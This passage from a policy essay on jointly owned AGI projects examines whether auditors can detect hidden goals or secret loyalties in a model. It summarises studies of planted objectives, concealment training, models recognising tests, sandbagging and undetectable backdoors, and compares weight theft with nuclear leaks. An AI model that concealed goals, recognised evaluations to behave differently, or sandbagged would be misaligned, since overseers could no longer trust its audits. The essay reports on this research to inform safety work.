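People have to read those documents because rerunning the training cannot show whether they match the specification. The parties might publish the hash of a specification that puts everyone's interests first, while the developer commits to sample answers that consistently favour the host state. Every segment would still match when rerun, because the developer trained on those answers. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that a developer has openly committed to. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule serves its purpose.

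Even if the sample answers follow the specification perfectly, verifiers can use the record to confirm what the developer did, but not what the model learned. Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, though it lets an auditor know which ones may be present. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to value smiles instead of happiness. Verifiers could have rerun every segment of its training and obtained identical weights each time without any warning of what it would do.

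## Checking what the trained model aims at

The third claim in a pledge is that the trained model pursues the written target, so verifiers who have rerun the training still have to examine the model itself. They can test its behavior, inspect its internal calculations, and search its training data. Each method can turn up evidence of a hidden goal, but none can yet show that a model doesn't have one.

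### Why examiners can't read weights like a contract

Each weight in a model takes part in calculations about many subjects, and each subject involves many weights. No single weight means "favour the host state", so no one can find that aim by reading one weight, as a lawyer can find an obligation by reading one clause of a contract.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, are just as hard to read. Suppose a tiny model has two activations and represents France by the direction (1, 1) and medicine by (1, −1). A question about French hospitals might produce (3, 1), which is two parts France and one part medicine. The first number alone, 3, doesn't show how much came from each subject. Large models have thousands of activations at each step but represent far more concepts than that, so the directions overlap.

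Researchers use a simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to separate activations into such directions, known as features. They have to guess what each feature means from the texts that activate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found a feature that activated whenever their test model did what they had secretly trained it to do. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Even a clearly labelled feature shows only that the model represents a concept. For example, a model needs a concept of France whether it treats France fairly or favours it.

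Behavioural tests don't require anyone to interpret activations, but they cover only situations the testers think of. Searching the training data can reveal a suspicious set of examples, but not what the model learned from them.

### The auditing game of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a language model to test whether auditors could find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The goal was to get high scores from the grading program used in training by exploiting its mistakes.

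The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed faults in such graders, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these faults, but left a few out of this training. The model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to keep the aim secret when questioned.

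Four teams then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

This is encouraging for joint owners, who could demand the same access, but it was a small experiment with one model. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find. The training data contained documents that openly described the supposed faults, and a developer who wanted to favour its own government would be very unlikely to leave such documents there.

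Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment by planting a hidden goal in Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Two questioning techniques that had produced hints in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original experiment produced almost none in theirs. They also found a feature inside the model that was a promising lead. But they already knew the hidden goal and ran no blind audit, so they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the goal.

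AI systems can also do the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that found the goal in the original game 13% of the time. Single investigators tended to fixate on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both rates may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic developed it using the same game.

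### Success rates in 2026

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger benchmark of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

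| Help given to the auditor | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | The auditor writes its own questions | 35.5% |
| Ready-made test conversations | The auditor reads summaries of them | 30.9% |
| Prefilled answers, in batches | The model continues an answer that another program began | 51.6% |
| User sampling, in batches | The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
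| Text completion, in batches | The model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |

User sampling, in which the auditor has a model write the users' messages, was especially good at exposing one kind of favouritism. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With user sampling, the models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the models treated staff of different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

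Tools for inspecting a model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but slightly lowered it on those with stronger training in concealment. An auditor could also draw the wrong conclusion from useful evidence, or waste time on a false lead.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from examples and had the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group better resembles the advanced models that auditors will face. Their auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so an auditor running on a more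 capable model might do better.

Every model in AuditBench hid something, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model that hid nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, that included such models. One team trained some models to conceal their abilities and gave others harmless but odd behaviors. A second team could not reliably tell the two groups apart and wrongly flagged harmless models, even though it could inspect the models' activations. It did somewhat better when it could train the models, but still misjudged most of them.

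Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to those that arise by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines whether high scores reflect better tools or just the way researchers made the test models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

AuditBench could make audits look easier or harder than they would be in practice. Narrow training can leave obvious traces, which makes an audit too easy. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that it can also damage a model's general abilities, and that one inspection tool worked better on models with less damage. A 58% success rate on AuditBench is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it does not mean a 58% chance of catching a dishonest developer.

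### Models that recognise a test

All these methods become less reliable if a model can tell that someone is testing it. An examiner might see fair behaviour in every test and learn nothing about how the model treats real users.

Developers already report this problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic reported in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had often seen the model remark that it was being tested. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

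Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and examiners can check that reasoning for signs that a model has recognised a test or is pursuing a different goal. This evidence is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning without changing what it does.

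Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the programs that grade a model in training, but they don't always succeed. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that an error had exposed the reasoning to the grading code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much the exposure had changed the way the models reason. A dishonest developer could go further and train a hidden behaviour directly, so that the model never needs to reason about it in writing.

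Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, propose training a less capable model on the suspect model's answers to everyday questions, then examining this weaker copy. They hope the copy will pick up the hidden behaviour without the skill to conceal it. They tested this on 14 of the AuditBench models. When asked most directly, the original models described their hidden behaviour in about 22% of answers, compared with 65% for the copies at the point in training when they described it most often.

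The gain largely disappeared when the copy started from a different base model than the original, and it was much smaller when the original had the stronger concealment training. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that their test models had learned to keep a secret, not to recognise an audit and plan around it. Nobody has yet built a test model that reliably does the latter.

### Exchanging the names

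A consortium that suspected favouritism could run a more specific test. Examiners would write a request involving two parties, then swap the parties' names and run it again. For example, the request might come from a health agency asking how to divide 10,000 vaccine doses between Canada and Kenya, with invented patient numbers for each. The second version would swap the two countries' numbers. If the model considers only need, the two countries' shares of the doses should swap as well.

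Researchers have used similar pairs to study bias in medicine. Wang and colleagues trained models to let a patient's sex, age or race influence their answers, for instance by diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. They then compared the models' answers to cases with and without the relevant detail.

The owners would have to agree beforehand on what counts as favouritism, or they would argue about it when they saw the results. A program should replace the countries' names with letters before anyone grades the answers. Examiners should also run each version several times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. They could make the tests harder to recognise by adapting requests from ordinary users, with private details removed.

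Suppose the examiners run 3,000 such tests and find no favouritism. If the model favoured someone in a share *p* of situations like these, the chance of finding no case in 3,000 tests would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the examiners can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. If the model answered 10 million such requests a day, it could still favour someone in up to 10,000 of them.

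The bound applies to the whole set of names. If the examiners divided the 3,000 tests equally among nine founding members and the company that built the model, each would get 300 tests, and the bound for each would be about 1%. The examiners would need 30,000 tests in total to reach 0.1% for each.

Counting clear cases of bias could miss a slight but constant one, so graders could also score how well each answer serves the party concerned. If scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by 2 points for reasons unrelated to the name, graders could use 3,000 pairs to measure the average difference to within about 0.1 points. A difference that small might still matter in a model that advises governments on every trade negotiation.

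A clean result provides no assurance about rare triggers outside the situations tested. The model might favour one country only during a naval blockade or when a message contains a particular phrase. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty of this kind in models, making them favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Testers who could only converse with the models found nothing with standard questions when they didn't know which politician to ask about, and usually found nothing when they did. When the researchers already knew both the politician and the circumstances, swapping in other politicians' names helped to confirm whom the model favoured.

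Lamerton and Roger consider it too expensive to try every combination of possible beneficiary and trigger. A consortium could narrow the possible beneficiaries by starting with its own members, but it would have no similar way to narrow the triggers. Searching the training data worked better than questioning the models, even when the planted examples were a small part of the data. A joint owner with the full training record could search it too, although a careful developer might disguise the examples.

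Checking also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, in some kinds of model, a trainer can plant behaviour that no feasible examination would detect, even with full access to the model. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

### What several owners could add

Each joint owner can appoint its own auditors and give them the model's weights, its training data and permission to retrain copies. A private company may not give its embedded evaluators this much access.

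Suppose each of nine founders commissions an audit with a 22.2% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, the success rate on the hardest AuditBench models. If the audits were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is about 90%. In practice the chance would be lower, especially if the auditors all used the same tools and so missed the same things.

More audits also mean more false alarms. If nine independent audits each had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging the model, there would be a 61% chance of at least one false alarm. A founder that wanted to delay the project might even welcome one, so the other founders would need to be able to repeat the test that produced it.

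Rivalry gives each founder a reason to check carefully whether the model favours another founder. Japan's auditors, for example, would want to know whether it favours the United States, and would have no reason to keep quiet if it did. But no founder has the same reason to check whether the model favours all nine founders over everyone else. The project could partly correct this by letting auditors from non-member countries choose some of the names and situations in the tests.

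Sharing ownership doesn't give the founders an agreed way to measure whether a model serves all of humanity. One founder might want the vaccine to go wherever it saves the most lives, while another wants it divided equally per person. A model could follow either rule and pass the name-swapping test. So could a model that refused every request, or one that gave worse answers to poor people everywhere. The test measures only impartiality between names, which is a small part of what the pledge promises.

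Joint control does not give the owners a reliable method for checking the model's goals. If no known technique can find a particular kind of hidden goal, nine governments will all miss it, and their unanimous approval might make outsiders more confident than the evidence justifies.

Optimists can reply that the methods are improving quickly and that the main obstacle is access to the model and its training data. In the 2025 game, only the team without the weights or the training data failed. The weaker copies that Prasanna and colleagues recommend should start from an earlier version of the suspect model, which normally only its developer has.

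*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that needs such access. Examiners write a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect, then train a copy of the model on them while letting only a small share of its weights change. This limited training brings out the behaviour if the model already tends towards it, whereas a model without that tendency usually needs to change more of its weights to learn it.

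The researchers divide a behaviour's score after limited training by its score after unrestricted training. They tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When the limited training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model.

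Examiners have to guess the behaviour but not its trigger, which is a major advantage over swapping names. A consortium could train separate copies of the model, each on examples that favour a different founder, and see whether the model learns to favour one founder unusually easily. Kane and colleagues have not tried this or compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Access helps, as the optimists say, and joint owners can provide it. But Taylor and colleagues' auditors misjudged most of the models they examined, even though they could inspect and eventually train them. In AuditBench, the most successful tools didn't require access to activations.

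Owners with full access could at least measure how good their auditors are. They could plant a loyalty to one founder in some copies of the model, leave others alone, and ask the auditors to tell them apart. Suppose the owners initially think there is a 10% chance that the real model has a hidden loyalty. If their auditors find 30% of the planted loyalties and never accuse a clean copy, a clean audit of the real model reduces that chance only to about 7%. If they find 90%, it falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that a real hidden loyalty would be no harder to find than the planted ones.

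## Handling seizure, leaks, withdrawal and rival projects

An audit covers only the model that the auditors examined. The fourth claim in a pledge, that no party can later change the model on its own, must still hold if the host state seizes the machines, a thief copies the weights or a member leaves. A rival project would not make the claim false but could make it much less important, because a jointly controlled model gives little protection against a more powerful one built elsewhere.

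| Failure | Early sign | Available response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The host replaces foreign staff or disconnects monitoring equipment | Shut down the machines, then withhold chips and chipmaking equipment | Copying can take minutes; a supply cut takes months or years to hurt |
| Leak | Unusual outgoing data, or staff asking about work that isn't theirs | Cut off access and warn the other members | A thief can use the weights at once, and nobody can recall them |
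| Withdrawal | A member stops sending staff or records, then gives notice | Disable or remove its chips and settle who may change the target | Often a year's notice |
| Rival project | Large orders for chips and electricity | Inspect, then cut off trade | Training takes weeks or months; penalties may take longer |

### Seizure by the host state

A host state could send troops into the data centres, which its partners would notice. It could also copy the decrypted weights while the model runs, perhaps without their knowledge. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes, so the partners would probably have too little time to meet. Kill switches might stop the machines in the data centres, but they would not affect a copy stored elsewhere.

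The partners could then threaten the host. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that countries might gain access to a leading project's weights by threatening war or refusing to supply essential components for making chips. The Netherlands and Japan, as founding members, could threaten to withhold those components. But the chips already in the host's data centres would keep working, and a host with an AGI might not need new ones for some time.

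A host may not have to seize anything if its partners had little access in the first place. By the mid-1970s, for example, Iran shared ownership of Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France, with Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, French law alone governed the plant and only France had access to the technology.

Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled it to buy 10% of the Eurodif plant's enriched uranium. It paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The two countries argued over the money until the end of 1991, when they agreed that Iran would get back $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium again, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract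 had expired in 1990, and Iran never received any.

Iran still owned 10% of Eurodif indirectly, because its atomic energy organisation held 40% of Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 settlement Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. It was entitled only to dividends, and France blocked those in 2007 after the UN Security Council froze the atomic energy organisation's funds.

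Iran cancelled first and later accepted a settlement that gave it no uranium, so this was not simply confiscation by France. Many governments were also glad that Iran received no fuel. But Iran could not have used its 10% stake to run the plant, learn how it worked or take its share of the output. A co-owner of an AI project would be in much the same position if it had dividends and a vote but no share of the key, no engineers on site and no computers of its own.

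The dispute also gave Iran an argument for enriching uranium at home. When several governments later discussed supplying Iran with fuel, it objected to France's participation because of the earlier failure to deliver, The Hindu reported. A government shut out of a joint AI project might likewise decide to build its own.

### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Urenco, another uranium company, shared its technology among its partners. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The partnership is still one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium, but it also had one of the most damaging leaks in nuclear history.

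Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, recounts that within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to offer Pakistan's prime minister his help. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

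*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, attributes much of the leak to poor Dutch security. Khan received secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. The partners' joint commission had to approve anyone from outside the three partner countries working on the project, but a security officer failed to tell the commission about Khan. Khan also took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. The file records only the British view, and British officials had an interest in blaming the Dutch.

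How much Khan took is still uncertain. The Dutch government's published report could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website about nuclear energy. A broadcast summarised on the same site in 2005 revealed that the government had kept a more serious finding from parliament since 1979, namely that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge.

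### Whether more partners mean more leaks

Critics of joint projects can point out that the German designs were in the Netherlands only because of the partnership, so a Dutch mistake gave away German secrets. A British minister told Parliament in 1979 that the three governments had agreed on the security rules but each applied them on its own territory (Hansard, 1979). Lax security in one country could therefore expose the other partners' secrets.

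Suppose nine partners each have a 1% chance per year of a serious leak. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9%. If one partner is careless and its own risk is 10%, the danger to all nine nearly doubles, to about 17%.

But Khan was not an agent of any partner government. A purely Dutch project could have hired the same man and made the same mistakes, although it would have had fewer German designs for him to steal. National projects also leak. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, lost secrets to the Soviet Union through Theodore Hall, an American, as well as through Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team.

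Partners can also prevent leaks. The British or Germans might well have refused to let Khan work on the project if the security officer had asked them. I think the risk of leaks probably depends less on the number of governments than on how many people and contractors have access and whether anyone enforces the rules on them. A joint AI project could reduce the risk by giving one security office the right to inspect every contractor, instead of relying on nine national ones.

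Detection was slow despite early signs. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his work. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could learn more about his activities. The British file suggests the seriousness of what he had done became clear only in 1979. In January 1980 an MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. She neither confirmed nor denied the delay, but said she had made her concern very clear to the Dutch prime minister (Hansard, 1980).

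Pakistan needed more than two years to turn the blueprints into working machines. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could run them the same day on rented computers. A project can gain time by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. With a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, enough for about 10 million short answers, stealing 2 terabytes would take 100 days. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, and it would do little to protect training methods, which may fit in a few pages of notes.

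### What a departing member keeps

Members may also leave openly. The treaty behind Urenco, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), let any of the three countries leave after ten years if it gave one year's notice. The members would then negotiate the consequences, and the rules on secrecy, inspection and the use of the technology for weapons would stay in force until they agreed otherwise. All three countries had to accept any amendment in writing.

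Even a member that stays can use shared technology for its own purposes. In June 2026 Britain formally asked Urenco to support its plan to produce fuel for military reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the treaty bars the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs and bars members from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. But the treaty doesn't explicitly bar a member with nuclear weapons from building a separate military plant.

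Britain's partners could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through their shares in the company that makes them, but the panel thinks this is unlikely. The Dutch government told its parliament that Urenco had to cooperate and that, when the company began, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence. An AI treaty that restricted only the joint model could have the same gap, because members could use what their engineers had learned to build models that served their own governments.

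MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, a country normally can't leave such a treaty unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In practice, nobody could easily force a major power to stay. If the United States left, half of the project's computers would be on its territory, and probably the company that built the model too. A smaller member would keep its engineers' knowledge and any data centre it hosted. It would also keep its share of the key, unless the others replaced the key and destroyed every copy of the old file.

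Withdrawal could also change who controls the target. In the main version of the plan, four of the nine founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, can block a new target. If those four leave in protest and the project counts only the remaining five, the two-thirds majority needed to set a target falls from six founders to four. The United States and three of its remaining partners could then adopt the target that the four had opposed.

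If the requirement instead stayed at six, five founders could never meet it, so they could not correct even a dangerous mistake. A treaty could deal with this by freezing the target during the notice period while allowing a few members to suspend the model in an emergency. The members would also need to agree beforehand on how to count votes after someone leaves, since they are unlikely to agree during the dispute.

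The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, proposes a much stricter withdrawal clause in *Article XV*. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors make sure that it could not develop dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to hand over its large groups of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face action from the remaining members if credible evidence showed that it was working on superintelligence.

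A country that wanted to leave to build its own AI would have little reason to comply with a notice period. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ended. When it resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Notice gives the other members time to respond, but they still have to agree on a response.

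### The ban on outside training

Even if a joint project followed its target perfectly, another developer could train a model that served only that developer. MAGIC and MacAskill's plan therefore forbid advanced training outside the project. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member needs the project's approval to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. The member must also accept oversight to confirm that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

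Members that follow the rules may buy advanced chips. Non-members in good standing receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that breaks the rules loses these benefits and all AI-related trade. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision.

The list of major decisions leaves out approving an outside training run and changing the limit. If both count as ordinary decisions, the United States can settle them alone, so it could approve large runs by its own companies and refuse everyone else's. Its partners would have good reason to ask that both be made major decisions.

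The trade penalty would also have to be severe. In the earlier race example, a rival with 50% belief in the pledge will race unless the penalty for racing exceeds 0.275. That penalty was 0.1, so the loss of trade would have to add at least 0.175, or at least 0.4 if the rival doesn't believe the pledge at all. A country that depends on imported chips might fear such a loss, but one that makes its own chips and expects to finish first might accept it.

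### How the limit ages

A fixed limit becomes weaker as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ today will need 10²⁷ ÷ *g*³ in three years. The table also gives a rough training time on 10,000 H100 chips, assuming each carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 10,000 chips |
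|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | About 8 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | About 107 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | About 13 days |

With a sixfold gain, the run would also be smaller than the secret runs of 10²⁵ operations in Shavit's inspection example, so inspectors could miss it.

Estimates of the actual gain vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, performance that originally took 10²⁷ operations would take between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ three years later.

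The sixfold figure is therefore slightly above the fast end of that range. But the estimate mostly covers how well models predict text, and it ends in 2023, so it leaves out later advances in reinforcement learning and in letting models reason for longer before they answer. A limit on training operations also does not cover some of these gains, because a developer can improve a model's answers by using more computing power when people use the model.

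The draft treaty lets the project adjust the limit, but the project would have to guess the right pace. If it lowered the limit threefold each year while efficiency improved sixfold, a developer just under the limit after three years could match a model that once needed 8 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times the original limit. If it lowered the limit sixfold each year instead, the limit would by then be below the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Many more companies would then need permission, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centres.

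### One project or several

A ban that worked would also be dangerous, because only the joint project would have the most powerful AI, and anyone who captured it would have no equal competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a similar choice for Western countries and tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. The note calls the question very uncertain and warns against being confident that centralising would be good.

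Competing developers have the skill to examine one another's models and a reason to expose wrongdoing. A single project would have fewer such critics, so an insider might more easily plant a secret loyalty in the model. Competitors also have to sell good AI to the public to stay in business, while a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent institutions to resist a coup.

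The project's rules could limit these dangers. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But its managers could later reverse that policy, whereas competitors that own their models don't need the managers' permission to operate. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances.

MacAskill's main argument for a monopoly is that a developer with no close competitor could pause for several months when its AI began to improve quickly, and use the time to test it and correct mistakes. Five companies in a race would find it hard to pause together, and any one of them might release a dangerous model. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

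How much time a monopoly would gain depends on who is outside it. A project that combined American and allied computers might get further ahead of China and so be able to slow down later. But China might respond by combining its own companies, and the American government might refuse to pause if it had justified the project as a way to beat China. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project could spend more on protecting its weights but would be the most valuable target for spies.

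MacAskill and Hadshar reply that private competition may not last. They expect a government to take over any company that is about to build AGI, perhaps in haste and without involving other countries. If they are right, the choice is between control by one government and control by several. Competition among five American companies would give the world little protection if the American government could seize all five.

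An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each project has an independent 2% chance per year of being captured by someone who wants to rule the world. With one project, the yearly chance that such a person controls all the leading AI is 2%. With five, the chance that at least one is captured is about 10%, but the chance that all five are is about one in 300 million. Five projects are therefore safer than one if the other four can resist a captured one, and more dangerous if the captured project is so far ahead that they can't.

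The members of a joint project could supply some of the same protection by checking one another. This would require people who understand the model well enough to notice a hidden change, and computers to run it on without relying on the host. A ban on outside training makes both harder to keep, because engineers in the smaller countries would have no advanced models of their own to work on. The project could partly make up for this by paying for independent teams in several countries, each with enough access to repeat important tests.

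If governments banned training outside the joint project before joint custody worked, the host state would control the only leading project and could copy the model's weights whenever the model ran. Governments could instead begin by inspecting several competing developers and negotiating the power to pause them all. Some of the race would continue, but no host would gain a monopoly before its partners could reliably stop it from using the model alone.
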